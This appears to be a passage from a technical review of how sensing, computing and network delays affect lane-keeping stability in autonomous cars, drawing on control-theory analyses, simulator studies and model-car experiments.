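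Looking ahead helps because it gives the controller heading information. A car that keeps going straight will be at *y* + *v*·*T*·θ after *T* seconds, so Voros and Varszegi point out that steering by that future position adds a heading term to the position term. However, looking ahead also slows the return to the path. *Model- and Acceleration-based Pursuit Controller for High-Performance Autonomous Racing* (2022) describes a racing car whose engineers wanted a short look-ahead for quick convergence. The natural frequency of pure pursuit is √2 · *v*/*d*, where *d* is the look-ahead distance, so it rises with speed, and the car became unstable at higher speeds. The engineers solved this by making the look-ahead distance grow with speed.

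Murphy also included the filter that smooths the camera's noisy lane measurements. A filter with time constant *F* adds lag, and without any other delay the loop is stable only if *F* is shorter than the look-ahead time *d*/*v*. With a delay τ as well, Murphy derives a simple test for whether some steering gain can stabilise the vehicle:

arcsin((*d* − *vF*) / (*d* + *vF*)) > τ · √(*v* / (*dF*))

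The left side is the largest phase lead from look-ahead after subtracting the filter's lag, and the right side is the lag from the delay at the same frequency. One of Murphy's examples has a speed of 25 m/s, a look-ahead of 9 m, a filter constant of 0.15 s and a delay of 0.1 s. The left side is 0.424 and the right side is 0.430, so the vehicle narrowly fails the test. Murphy notes that a near miss may still allow a stable gain, because the best frequency is slightly lower than the one in the test. In this example a reduced gain does stabilize the vehicle, but the phase margin never exceeds about 8°, far below the usual 30° to 45°. Without the filter, the same vehicle would tolerate a delay of 0.19 s at the standard gain. Smoothing the measurements can thus reduce stability as much as the computing delay does.

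Ollero and Heredia (1995), in *Stability analysis of mobile robot path tracking*, extended the analysis to paths of constant curvature, again with pure pursuit as the test case. Heredia and Ollero (2007), in *Stability of autonomous vehicle path tracking with pure delays*, reported tests on two outdoor vehicles, a HMMWV and ROMEO-3R. Predictions from simple models held up on both, although Heredia and Ollero note that it is difficult to experiment with real vehicles close to the stability limit.

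### Tyre slip

The dynamic bicycle model lets the tyres slip, meaning they roll at a small angle to the direction they point. When the front wheels turn, the front tyres slip and push the nose sideways, and the car starts to rotate. The rotation makes the rear tyres slip too, and their force balances the turning effect of the front tyres. The model adds two variables, the yaw rate and the sideslip angle, which is the angle between the car's direction of travel and the direction its body points.

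Slip changes both the strength and the timing of the response. Most production cars understeer, which means that at higher speeds they turn less for the same wheel angle. Murphy describes the effect with a factor that multiplies the response of the kinematic model:

ℓ / (ℓ + *K* · *v*²)

The understeer gradient *K* is positive for an understeering vehicle. The HMMWV's was 0.8° of extra wheel angle for each *g* of sideways acceleration.

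*Impact of Network-Induced Delays on Autonomous Vehicle Steering Stability* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives data for a 1,270 kg car with a similar gradient, about 1° per *g*. At 20 m/s the factor is 0.81. The weaker response alone would raise the critical delay of the worked example from 0.74 s to about 0.83 s, but the tyres also add about 60 ms of lag. The two effects almost cancel, and the full calculation gives 0.76 s. At 40 m/s the factor falls to 0.51 and the critical delay is 0.45 s, compared with 0.37 s in the kinematic model. This raises the critical delay distance from 15 m to 18 m. The kinematic model therefore slightly underestimates the delay this car can tolerate, though the car tolerates more because it responds less to its steering.

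### Oversteering cars

An oversteering car turns more sharply as it speeds up, because its rear tyres must slip more than its front tyres to carry their share of the load. Its *K* is negative, so the factor ℓ / (ℓ + *K* · *v*²) exceeds one and grows without limit as the car approaches its critical speed, √(−ℓ/*K*). The controller's effective gain grows with this factor, so the car can tolerate less delay even before it reaches that speed.

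Above the critical speed, the car is unstable even with its front wheels held straight. A slight rotation makes the rear slip outwards, which speeds up the rotation. Like the broomstick, the car now has an unstable pole *p*, so its delay margin cannot exceed 2/*p*, and steering more gently no longer lets it tolerate a long delay.

*Stability Analysis of a Hierarchical Lane-keeping Controller with Feedback Delay* (Vörös and Takács) considers a car with stiffer tyres at the front than at the rear and its centre of mass midway between the axles. With the front wheels held rigidly, these data imply oversteer and a critical speed of about 28 m/s. At 40 m/s, *p* would be about 0.8 per second, so a rotation would double in less than a second. The delay margin could be at most about 2.4 s. That is much longer than most latencies in driving systems, but a practical controller reaches only a fraction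 of it and must also keep the car in its lane.

### The steering motor

The kinematic model assumes that the front wheels reach the commanded angle instantly. Werner and colleagues measured a steering delay of 140 ms on their Mercedes-AMG. If the steering in the worked example behaves as a simple lag of that length, the critical delay drops from 0.74 s to 0.61 s. A lag that is short compared with the weaving period reduces the critical delay by roughly its own length.

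A steering motor also needs its own fast control loop. Beregi, Takács and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical steering control for a front wheel drive automated car*, modelled a car at 15 m/s with an outer loop that chooses the steering angle and an inner loop that applies the torque to reach it. Raising the outer loop's delay from 0.1 s towards 0.3 s steadily shrank the range of stable gains, and a weaker motor shrank it further. The inner loop became unstable at a delay of a millisecond or two, depending on its strength, so the researchers recommend running it about 1,000 times a second. An unstable outer loop makes the car weave at up to 3 to 5 Hz, while an unstable inner loop shakes the wheels at 100 to 150 Hz.

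In one of their simulations, the kinematic formula overestimated the delay the car could tolerate. With *k*₁ = 0.15 per metre and *k*₂ = 0.8, the formula gives a critical delay of 0.205 s, so the car should just be stable with the simulated outer delay of 0.2 s, but in the model with tyres and a steering motor it weaved continuously. With *k*₁ = 0.01 per metre, the formula gives 0.33 s, and the simulated car was stable.

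Steering gains also don't transfer well between models. For a delay of 0.5 s at 20 m/s, the best gains that Vörös and Takács found are more than four times those of the kinematic model. This is probably because the steering motor in their model is weak compared with the tyres' tendency to straighten the wheels, so the wheels at first reach only about a third of the commanded angle.

### Separate delays for position and heading

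A car may measure its heading with a fast gyroscope and its position with a slower camera or satellite receiver, so the two terms of the control law have different delays. Vörös and Takács drew stability charts showing which combinations of *k*₁ and *k*₂ are stable for each pair of delays. Their model includes tyre slip and the steering motor, and assumes a speed of 20 m/s.

Increasing the heading delay sharply shrank the stable region, while increasing the position delay mainly changed its shape and made some unstable combinations of gains stable. This fits heading's role as the damping term, since delayed damping can amplify the oscillation.

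When the gains were tuned for the best performance at each pair of delays, a longer heading delay did little harm below about 0.8 s and sometimes helped. With a position delay of 0.75 s and a heading delay of 0.25 s, the simulated car made a slow, smooth 3 m lane change. With the heading delay also at 0.75 s and new, smaller gains, it reached the new lane considerably sooner. Li, Takacs and Stepan, in *Exploring the optimal feedback delays of a lane-keeping controller*, also found combinations in which a longer delay speeds up convergence.

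These results hold for a linear model with constant, exactly known delays, and the comparison allows new gains for each pair of delays, so they do not show that delay is desirable in general. They do suggest that an engineer who speeds up only one sensor should retune the controller, because the old gains may not suit the new delays.

### Bends

On a bend, the controller needs a steady steering angle in addition to its corrections. In *The effects of road curvature on the stability of path-following*, Vörös and Takács compute this angle from the road's curvature, add it as a feedforward term, and delay only the corrections. At 20 m/s with 0.5 s of delay, the stable region shifted only slightly, even on the tightest bend the tyres could hold, with a radius of roughly 40 m. But the best value of *k*₁ fell to less than a third of its value on a straight road, and a car that kept its straight-road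 gains overshot when it entered the bend.

Low-speed manoeuvres have much tighter bends. Ji and colleagues simulated a remotely driven car crossing a car park at up to 4 m/s with a latency of 0.341 s, which gives a delay distance of up to 1.4 m. The car parked without visible error on a path whose tightest bend had a radius of 80 m. With the same gains, it crossed the boundaries of its parking space on a path with a bend of 8 m radius. The late steering had more effect on the tighter path because the curvature changed within a few metres, whereas a bend of constant radius, as in the Budapest analysis, gives the car time to settle.

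### Checking the charts on a real car

In *Connectivity-Based Delay-Tolerant Control of Automated Vehicles*, Beregi, Avedisov and colleagues (2023) compared such a chart with the behavior of a real car on a test track at 15 m/s. The car steered by satellite positioning, and its loop had a delay of about 0.8 s, much of it from estimating the car's position. They tested 60 pairs of gains three times each and recorded whether the sideways swings grew or shrank. The results agreed well with the calculated stability boundary. They also simulated two of the pairs, one stable on the track and one unstable, and found that a model without the delay would predict stability for both.

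The boundary applies only to small errors. In *Safe Lane-Keeping with Feedback Delay*, Vörös, Takács and Orosz modelled the same kind of loop with tyres of limited grip, at 15 m/s and 0.7 s of delay. For many gains inside the stable region, the car recovered from a small disturbance but swung ever more widely after a larger one. On the track, some gains produced both outcomes, depending on the car's starting position and angle. The gains that worked from every tested start lay roughly in a smaller "safe zone", where the model predicted that the car could recover from swings of at least 2 m. In simulation, smoothly limiting the steering command to 15° prevented a spin that the original controller caused.

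### Delay that varies over a network

If a remote computer steers the car over a mobile network, the delay changes from one command to the next. Li and colleagues studied this case with the dynamic bicycle model at 80 km/h. Their controller feeds back only the sideslip angle and the yaw rate, so it steadies the car but does not keep it in a lane.

With constant delays, the strongest gains were stable at 0.1 s but not at 0.5 s, and intermediate gains were stable at 0.5 s but not at 1 s. The weakest gains were stable at every delay, because an understeering car stops rotating by itself when the wheels are straight, so weak enough feedback can never sustain an oscillation. Lane keeping cannot be stable at every delay, because a car that is off its path does not return to it by itself.

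Simulations then compared two designs, one based on the average delay and the other on the actual delay profile, over a good network and a congested one. On the good network, the delay averaged 0.28 s and peaked at 0.43 s. On the congested network, which lost 82.4% of its data packets, it averaged 0.37 s and peaked at 0.73 s. Each simulation began with a sudden disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The design based on the actual delay profile had root-mean-square errors in sideslip, yaw rate and steering angle that were 54% to 56% lower than the other design's on the good network and 62% to 67% lower on the congested one. It also shortened the yaw rate's settling time on the good network from 2.3 s to 0.23 s. Some oscillation remained on the congested network even with this design.

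In the simulations the car moved more steadily, but its distance from the lane centre was not measured. The design's stability guarantee also does not cover missing packets under command hold. It requires the delay to grow by less than one second per second, but the observation age grows at exactly that rate whenever a packet fails to arrive.

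## Simulated driving with added delay

In a simulator, researchers can repeat the same drive with a different delay each time, without risking injury. The simplest experiments leave out traffic and measure only how well the car keeps its lane.

### Lane keeping on an empty road

Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, simulated a car steered by a second computer over a network. The car drove at 30 km/h in CARLA and streamed video from one forward camera over Wi-Fi. The second computer found the lane lines by image processing without a neural network, computed the steering by pure pursuit, and sent the command back. They added constant delays to the video, and in two conditions also to the commands, but left all controller settings unchanged. They drove six routes five times under each of six conditions, for 180 runs.

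| Delay added to video (ms) | Delay added to commands (ms) | Measured total (ms) | Completed runs (of 30) | Lane crossings per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 71 | 30 | 0.4 |
| 75 | 0 | 145 | 28 | 4.0 |
| 150 | 0 | 220 | 15 | 15.1 |
| 225 | 0 | 296 | 11 | 22.1 |
| 150 | 75 | 294 | 9 | 18.8 |
| 225 | 100 | 395 | 3 | 16.8 |

The measured total is the sum of the median network times for the video and the commands, and excludes image processing time. It was about 70 ms even with no added delay.

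The car failed as control theory predicts, overshooting and swinging from side to side, first in the bends. Khalil and Kwon report that performance collapsed between 150 and 225 ms. In their results, the largest drop, from 28 completed runs to 15, came when they raised the added delay from 75 to 150 ms, which increased the measured video latency from 136 to 211 ms. Their range therefore fits the measured latency better than the added delay.

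Their data also show no clear effect of where in the loop the delay occurs. The car completed 11 runs with 225 ms added to the video alone and 9 with 150 ms added to the video and 75 ms to the commands, a difference well within chance. Linear theory predicts this, because the phase lag around the loop depends only on the total delay.

Khalil and Kwon calculated the tracking error only from completed runs, so it can appear to improve as the driving gets worse. The 95th percentile of the error was 9.3 m when all 225 ms of delay was in the video, but 4.6 m when the same delay was split between video and commands. They attribute the apparent improvement to unstable runs that ended early and were therefore left out of the statistics.

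Three years earlier, Khalil and Kwon, in *ANEC* (2023), had raised the speed instead of the delay. In the Gazebo robot simulator, a neural network trained on recordings of a human driver steered a car around a three-lane track with sharp turns. At a top speed of 65 km/h, the car left its lane once and never left the track. At 90 km/h, it left its lane 11 times and the track 8 times. Khalil and Kwon attribute the deterioration to latency, since the car travels 38% further during the same delay. But the experiment can't separate latency from two other possible causes. At the higher speed, the tyres must supply 92% more sideways force in the same bend, and the network was driving outside its training data because the human driver had never exceeded 65 km/h.

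The model car of Couto and colleagues could still drive with longer delays. They built a digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its printed track, in the Webots simulator and drove it with the same network as the physical car. The network received camera frames that were 0 to 300 ms old. The car completed all four routes both without delay and at 300 ms. Its mean error was 2.2 cm without delay, and adding 27 ms, the median delay of the physical camera link, raised it by about 10%. The route most sensitive to delay has two turns in quick succession. Its error grew from 2.5 cm to between 11 and 12 cm at delays above 150 ms, while the errors on the other routes stayed below 10 cm.

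This tolerance is less impressive given the car's low speed and small size. At 0.15 m/s, the car travels 4.5 cm in 300 ms, or 0.19 times its wheelbase of 23.5 cm. A full-size car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m covers the same fraction of its wheelbase in 62 ms at 30 km/h. Khalil and Kwon's simulated car also completed every run at about that latency. Completing a route is also weak evidence of staying in a lane. An error of 11 to 12 cm is about half the model car's wheelbase. The equivalent error on the full-size car is 1.3 m, which would put it well over the line in most lanes.

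### Town routes with traffic

Weng and Yun tested a published network that takes the image from one front camera and the car's speed, and selects from a fixed set of driving commands. They drove it in the simulated town where its developers had trained it and in a second town not used in its training, on two routes in each. They ran each route once at each of three levels of traffic, making 12 runs: no traffic, 5 cars with about 7 pedestrians, and 20 cars with about 27 pedestrians. They repeated the 12 runs at added delays of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 ms for two fine-tuned variants of the network, each at full image resolution and at 75% of the width and height.

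With up to 100 ms of added delay, each of the four configurations completed 11 or 12 of its 12 runs, and at most 3 runs included a collision. At 150 ms, collisions rose sharply and the completion rate began to fall. At 200 ms, no configuration completed more than one run, and 10 to 12 of the 12 runs included a collision.

Traffic cannot explain most of this drop in success, because the car usually failed to follow the route even on empty roads. Four of every 12 runs had no other road users, and at most one run succeeded at 200 ms, so at least three of those four failed.

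Lane crossings increased at shorter delays than failures to complete the route did. At full resolution, the car crossed lane lines an average of 9.8 times per route with 100 ms of delay and 66.5 times with 150 ms, although it completed 11 of 12 runs at both delays. The standard deviation at 150 ms was 76, larger than the average, so a few very bad runs account for much of the increase.

Weng and Yun tested a system that switches between the two resolutions. Reducing the image to 75% of its width and height leaves 56% of the pixels, which reduces the computation needed. Lane lines remain easy to recognise, but traffic lights become harder to read. The system therefore drives at the lower resolution, switches to full resolution within 5 m of a traffic light, and switches back once the car is more than 15 m away. The table compares this system with fixed resolutions, using an assumed delay for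 each resolution.

| Resolution and delay | Completed (of 12) | Runs with a collision | Lane crossings per route | Red lights run, all 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 50 ms | 12 | 2 | 6.7 | 42 |
| Full, 100 ms | 11 | 1 | 9.8 | 14 |
| Switching, 50 or 100 ms | 12 | 0 | 5.5 | 15 |
| 75%, 100 ms | 12 | 3 | 11.3 | 43 |
| Full, 150 ms | 11 | 7 | 66.5 | 18 |
| Switching, 100 or 150 ms | 12 | 0 | 10.8 | 17 |

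Red-light violations depended mainly on resolution and hardly on delay. At 75% resolution, the car ran 42 red lights with 50 ms of delay and 43 with 100 ms, but at full resolution it ran 14 to 18. Lane crossings depended mainly on delay. Switching to a higher resolution near traffic lights works because the car needs a sharp image only there, and the longer delay is too brief to do much harm to lane keeping.

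With 12 runs per row, the fall from 7 runs with a collision to none is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall from 2 or 3 to none could be chance. The switching used the exact locations of the traffic lights, which Weng and Yun suggest a real car could take from a map.

### Short routes with difficult situations

Bench2Drive has 220 short routes in CARLA covering 44 kinds of situation, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) defines the benchmark's success rate as the share of routes that the car completes without any infraction. The driving score is the average, across routes, of the percentage completed multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

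*SWIFT* reports a delay experiment on these routes with a system that runs two networks at different speeds. A video network with two billion parameters processes the recent camera history on one graphics processor. Each update takes 0.94 s, so the network produces a new description of the scene once a second. Ten times a second, a much smaller network on another processor decides where to drive, using the current camera images and the latest finished description, which is 1.0 to 1.9 s old. Each decision takes 110 ms because the small network doesn't wait for the large one.

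The team kept the simulation running during an added delay and held the previous throttle, brake and steering commands until the new ones took effect. They drove all 220 routes three times at each delay.

| Added delay (ms) | Successful runs (of 660) | Success rate | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 372 | 56% | 80.3 |
| 100 | 344 | 52% | 75.6 |
| 500 | 110 | 17% | 50.2 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1% | 11.3 |

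The loss at 100 ms is small but consistent. The three rounds without delay had 122 to 125 successes each, and the three at 100 ms had 112 to 117. The 1,000 ms delay approximates making every decision wait for the video network. *SWIFT* concludes that closed-loop driving requires a latency of about 100 ms, but the team tested no delays between 100 and 500 ms, so the data cannot show where in that range the driving becomes unacceptable.

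In another test, the team removed the current images and left the small network with only the older scene description. Even with no added delay, the success rate fell by 16.8 percentage points, and success in the emergency-braking situations fell from 88% to 62%. Old observations therefore reduce success even when the command arrives promptly. Part of the drop may have occurred because the network had been trained with current images and the team did not retrain it without them.

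### Slow perception and late braking

Other researchers have slowed down the perception software on purpose and counted the crashes. Many of their scenarios require the car to brake for something ahead, where delay acts differently than in steering. Weng and Yun give the stopping distance of a car with speed *v*, braking deceleration *a* and latency *L* as

*v*² / (2*a*) + *v* · *L*

A car travelling at 15 m/s and decelerating at 6 m/s² needs 19 m to stop. A latency of 0.3 s adds 4.5 m to that distance, and 3.2 s adds 48 m. Late braking causes a crash only if the gap ahead is too short, but late steering can make the car unstable even on an empty road.

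In simulated driving, longer perception delays led to more crashes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*, raised the inference time of a simulated car's perception from about 0.1 s to 3.2 s. With the added delay, the car hit the vehicle ahead in all 40 runs, which never happened at normal inference speed, and it also ran a red light. In *SlowPerception* (2024), delays of several seconds led to collisions or missed stop signs in 97% of cases on average, while delays of about 0.3 s led to none. *SlowTrack* (2023) reports an average crash rate of 95% for its largest slowdowns, about 30% for smaller ones and zero for normal operation.

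These figures do not isolate the effect of delay. Chen and colleagues note that the slowed perception also produced wrong results, and they had switched off emergency collision avoidance in the surrounding vehicles. Near-certain crashes after several seconds without current information are also unsurprising, and are weak evidence of what happens at delays of 100 to 300 ms, where lane keeping begins to fail.

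A delay too short to significantly raise a car's accident rate can still reduce its safety margin, so a test that counts only accidents can miss the effect. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes simulations in which a perception delay of 20 simulation cycles had no significant effect on the odds of an accident, while a delay of 40 cycles tripled them. The 20-cycle delay still reduced the smallest distance to another vehicle by 0.95 m, and the 40-cycle delay reduced it by 1.27 m.

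Occasional slow cycles also affect safety. *COLA* (2023) reduced the longest delays in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. In 329 difficult scenarios selected for the study, crashes fell by about 93% with Apollo and 61% with Autoware. In 8,000 scenarios with normal traffic, the changes caused no additional crashes.

### When the control period grows with the delay

The age of the observation behind a command depends on the control period as well as the stated delay. In Weng and Yun's experiment, the control period is also 150 ms when the delay is 150 ms. The command from an image taken at 0 ms therefore applies from 150 to 300 ms, so the observation's age rises from 150 to 300 ms and averages 225 ms. With the 50 ms period used for the shorter delays, it would have risen only to 200 ms and averaged 175 ms.

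The experiment in *SWIFT* works in the same way, because each new decision starts only when the previous command takes effect.

| Experiment | Added delay (ms) | Control period (ms) | Observation age (ms) | Average age (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and Yun | 0 | 50 | 0 to 50 | 25 |
| Weng and Yun | 50 | 50 | 50 to 100 | 75 |
| Weng and Yun | 100 | 100 | 100 to 200 | 150 |
| Weng and Yun | 150 | 150 | 150 to 300 | 225 |
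| Weng and Yun | 200 | 200 | 200 to 400 | 300 |
| *SWIFT* | 0 | 100 | 0 to 100 | 50 |
| *SWIFT* | 100 | 100 | 100 to 200 | 150 |
| *SWIFT* | 500 | 500 | 500 to 1,000 | 750 |
| *SWIFT* | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1,500 |

When delays are compared by average age, Weng and Yun's 150 ms is equivalent to a delay of 200 ms at a constant 50 ms period, and their 200 ms to 275 ms. This brings their result closer to that of Khalil and Kwon, whose car completed half its runs at a measured network latency of about 220 ms. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the controllers and routes differ.

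Only some of the comparisons change delay alone. Khalil and Kwon's do, because a constant network delay does not alter how often video frames arrive. The digital twin's sweep from 0 to 300 ms also does, because only the age of the camera frames changes. Weng and Yun's results isolate delay only between 0 and 50 ms, and those in *SWIFT* only between 0 and 100 ms. Driving did not deteriorate much over either range. The collapses at 200 ms and at 500 ms and above occurred with both a longer delay and less frequent commands.

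Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse experiment in *Beyond Planning*, fixing the latency at 0.1 s on a set of Bench2Drive routes and lengthening the period between perception updates. At five updates per second, driving collapsed when the car held its last command between updates, but not when a small control network continued to run 20 times a second. Between updates, this network shifts the last planned route to allow for the car's movement and uses fresh measurements of speed and yaw rate, so it is a form of plan tracking. A long control period can therefore ruin driving under command hold even at a latency the car otherwise tolerates.

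Lengthening the delay and the time between commands together realistically tests a slow neural network that must finish one image before starting the next, as DriveVA did on the electric van. The same test exaggerates the effect of delays that do not change the command rate, such as those from a slower network connection, a pipelined computer or a lagging steering motor.

### A cliff or a gradual decline

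Weng and Yun describe a "cliff" at around 150 ms, while Couto and colleagues call the decline in their digital twin graceful up to 300 ms. Speed explains much of the difference. In linear theory, steering worsens gently at first and steeply only near the loop's delay margin. The model car's delay distance never exceeded 5 cm, so the experiment may have stopped long before the loop reached that margin.

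The apparent effect of delay also depends on what is measured. Couto and colleagues plot the average error in centimetres, which can rise smoothly, whereas completing a route is all-or-nothing. A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a 3.5 m lane, has 0.85 m to spare on each side. If its swings grow from 0.4 m to 0.8 m, it still completes the route, but slightly larger swings take it over the line, where it may hit something. In Khalil and Kwon's tests, the first 75 ms of added delay multiplied lane crossings by ten but reduced the number of completed runs only from 30 to 28.

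A car in traffic has less room to recover from a swing. The model car drove alone on a printed track, where a wide turn reduced its accuracy by a few centimetres. In town, the same mistake can make a car hit oncoming traffic or a lamp post. Traffic probably worsened Weng and Yun's results at intermediate delays, although at 200 ms the car failed even without traffic.

Command hold also contributes to the cliff, because the control period grew with the delay. Each 50 ms increase in delay from 50 to 200 ms added 75 ms to the average observation age and gave the car fewer chances to correct a mistake. In the digital twin, by contrast, a longer delay did not make the commands less frequent.

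The results in *SWIFT* may look gradual partly because of the delays it tested. It has no measurements between 100 and 500 ms, so even a sudden drop in that range would look like a slope. The routes are also short, so an unstable car has less time to weave off the road before the finish.

Finally, each experiment tested a single driving policy or close variants of one. Weng and Yun's four configurations all came from the same trained network, so their agreement does not show that other networks would fail at 150 ms. The controller's settings also matter. For a pure pursuit controller like Khalil and Kwon's, the formula gives a critical latency of 220 ms at 30 km/h with a look-ahead of 3.5 m, but 440 ms with a look-ahead of 7 m. The thresholds from these experiments therefore depend on the whole setup and should not serve as general limits for autonomous cars.

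### What a simulator leaves out

Researchers usually add delay to a simulator that has very little of its own, whereas a real car starts with more. If a loop tolerates 200 ms in total and the steering takes up 140 ms, as on Werner and colleagues' Mercedes-AMG, about 60 ms is left for the camera, the network and all communication. Simulated cars include some of these effects. For example, the vehicle model that Wang and colleagues fitted limits how fast the steering can move. But unless the simulated steering matches that of a particular car, it is unknown how much more delay that car can tolerate.

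Most of these experiments also used constant delays. Khalil and Kwon excluded jitter and packet loss, and Weng and Yun leave jitter to future work. Couto and colleagues warn that their digital twin delays only the images and omits the erratic radio link that carries commands. A car that tolerates a steady 300 ms delay may not tolerate one that is usually 60 ms but occasionally jumps to 300 ms.

A neural network may also react differently to simulated and real images. If it steers more sharply on a real road than in simulation for the same sideways error, the real loop has a higher gain and tolerates less delay. Couto and colleagues reduced this problem by passing the simulated images through a network that makes them look like the physical camera's images. They have not yet repeated the delay sweep on the physical car.

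The benchmark software can also affect the result. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), Bench2Drive's controller steers towards the next target point on the route and overrides the model's steering. A test with that controller partly measures how well the controller handles delay, so the result may not apply to a car that uses the model's steering directly.

Success rates from a simulator cannot be read as crash rates on the road, because researchers choose the situations the car faces. Each Bench2Drive route contains a deliberately difficult event, and the system in *SWIFT* failed on 44% of its runs even without added delay. Simulated road users may also respond less sensibly than people, who often brake or swerve to avoid a car that drifts towards them. To learn how often a given delay causes accidents, researchers would need to know how often difficult situations arise in traffic and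 how the people in them react.

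## Model cars on physical tracks

A model car has a real camera, motor and steering servo, so it includes delays that simulators often omit. It can also crash repeatedly without hurting anyone, so researchers can raise the delay or the speed until it fails.

### Sixteen networks on a microcontroller

In *DeepPicarMicro*, Bechtel, Weng and Yun (2022) tested how accuracy and latency together affect driving. They ran the whole control loop of a 1:24 scale car on a Raspberry Pi Pico, a cheap microcontroller with 264 KB of working memory. They began with PilotNet, a network NVIDIA had used to steer a full-size car. It took 3 s to process each image on the Pico. A version with simpler arithmetic took 525 ms and lost only about one percentage point of accuracy.

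The car's camera delivered an image every 133 ms, so Bechtel and colleagues searched for network variants that could process an image within that time. Of 720 designs, 349 were fast enough, and the team trained all of these on images from the track. The car could only steer left, steer right or go straight. The team measured accuracy as the share of 2,500 held-out images for which the network chose the same option as the human driver.

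They then picked 16 networks and had each attempt ten laps. Seven of them were more than 80% accurate:

| Latency (ms) | Accuracy | Combined score | Laps finished (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 84.9% | 0.04 | 7 |
| 58 | 85.0% | 0.27 | 9 |
| 73 | 82.1% | 0.56 | 7 |
| 85 | 85.2% | 0.50 | 7 |
| 107 | 83.8% | 0.75 | 4 |
| 110 | 85.1% | 0.84 | 5 |
| 122 | 80.4% | 1.16 | 2 |

The other nine networks had accuracies of 63% to 78% and finished only 3 of their 90 laps.

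Of two networks with 85% accuracy, the one with a latency of 58 ms finished 9 of 10 laps and the one with a latency of 110 ms finished 5. A network with 82% accuracy and a latency of 73 ms finished 7. A gap as large as 9 to 5 would arise by chance about one time in seven. The results from all seven networks are stronger evidence. The four with latencies up to 85 ms finished 30 of 40 laps, and the three above 100 ms finished 11 of 30. Among the four faster networks, there is no clear trend between latency and laps finished.

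All the networks issued commands at the same rate, so the control period cannot explain the difference. It does make the relative difference in delay smaller, because it adds half a period, or 67 ms, to the average observation age for every network. That age was about 125 ms for the network with 58 ms of latency and 177 ms for the one with 110 ms, not counting delays in the camera and motors.

The latencies are predicted from the number of multiplications in each network. Measurements on 50 networks fitted this prediction almost perfectly, so it should introduce little error. A bigger problem is that the networks differ in structure as well as latency. Two networks with the same accuracy can make mistakes at different places on the track, and a mistake in a tight bend is more serious than one on a straight. Adding 52 ms of delay to the 58 ms network would have tested the effect of latency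 alone.

Bechtel and colleagues combined both properties into a score for choosing a network:

score = normalised validation loss + normalised latency

The validation loss is the network's average error on held-out images. Each term runs from 0 for the best network in the search to 1 for the worst, so a lower score is better. The score ranked most of the networks sensibly but failed for one with 75% accuracy and a latency of 39 ms. That network finished no laps, but its score of 0.58 was almost the same as that of the 82% network that finished 7, because its low latency offset its errors in the formula.

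### Accuracy and delay in the Udacity simulator

Bechtel and colleagues ran five networks in the Udacity driving simulator and added a wait after each inference to vary delay separately from accuracy. Inference took only 0.1 to 0.2 ms on a desktop computer. The table gives the time until the car crashed, averaged over five runs of at most 300 s each.

| Added delay (ms) | Loss 0.026 | Loss 0.030 | Loss 0.035 | Loss 0.040 | Loss 0.045 |
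|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 s | 300 s | 92 s | 81 s | 29 s |
| 20 | 300 s | 300 s | 84 s | 79 s | 30 s |
| 40 | 300 s | 300 s | 81 s | 78 s | 27 s |
| 60 | 300 s | 300 s | 79 s | 76 s | 28 s |
| 80 | 93 s | 59 s | 55 s | 60 s | 29 s |
| 100 | 43 s | 56 s | 39 s | 45 s | 28 s |

The most accurate network drove the full 300 s with up to 60 ms of added delay, but crashed after 93 s on average with 80 ms and after 43 s with 100 ms. The least accurate one crashed after about 29 s whatever the delay, because it could not stay on the road even without added delay.

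The grid also shows that the score can rank networks wrongly. A network with a loss of 0.035 and no delay scores 0.28 and crashes after 92 s. The most accurate network with 60 ms of delay has a worse score, 0.60, but never crashes. Because the score adds a term for error to a term for delay, less delay can always compensate for more error, but in this simulator the car stayed on the track only if both were below a limit. The added wait probably also lengthened the control period, as it did in Weng and Yun's later CARLA study, so the fall between 60 and 80 ms may not be due to delay alone.

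In another comparison of networks on a model car, accuracy again predicted driving quality poorly. Kim and Park (2026), in *Hardware-aware comparative study of lightweight convolutional neural networks*, ran several designs on a Raspberry Pi. The network that best fit the recorded driving overall shook the steering too quickly for stable control. NVIDIA's simpler network had the lowest latency, 61.1 ms, and drove stably. But Kim and Park attribute the failures to rapid changes in the steering commands, which a network can produce at any latency, so their result is weaker evidence about delay.

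### Driving fast and driving slowly are different tasks

*The Effects of Speed and Delays on Test-Time Performance* (Tampuu, Roosild and Uduste, 2024) describes tests at the University of Tartu with a 1:10 scale car that did all its computing on board. The car drove on a walled track 17 m long and 60 to 80 cm wide. A network controlled the steering while a person set the throttle.

They argue that a network trained at one speed has not learned to drive at another. If 0.3 s passes between seeing a bend and the wheels turning, the driver must decide to turn when the car is 21 cm from the place where it should start turning at 0.7 m/s, and 33 cm from it at 1.1 m/s. An image taken 27 cm before that place looks nearly the same at both speeds, but the recorded command is "turn" in fast driving and "straight on" in slow driving. Behavioural cloning therefore teaches the network a different response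 to nearly the same image at each speed.

To test this, they trained networks on laps at either 0.7 or 1.1 m/s and drove ten laps with each network at each speed. Another network, which could handle both speeds, had driven the training laps, so differences in human skill could not affect the result. The table gives the number of collisions with the walls.

| Network's input | Training speed | Collisions at 0.7 m/s | Collisions at 1.1 m/s |
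|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 0.7 m/s | 0 | 10 |
| One image | 1.1 m/s | 16 | 2 |
| Three images | 0.7 m/s | 0 | 20 |
| Three images | 1.1 m/s | 19 | 8 |

Networks trained on slow laps turned too late at high speed and hit the outside wall, the same mistake that a longer delay would cause. Networks trained on fast laps turned too early at low speed and hit the inside wall. Networks that took three successive images as input had a further problem. The images differ more when the car moves faster, and the training data contained no differences of that size.

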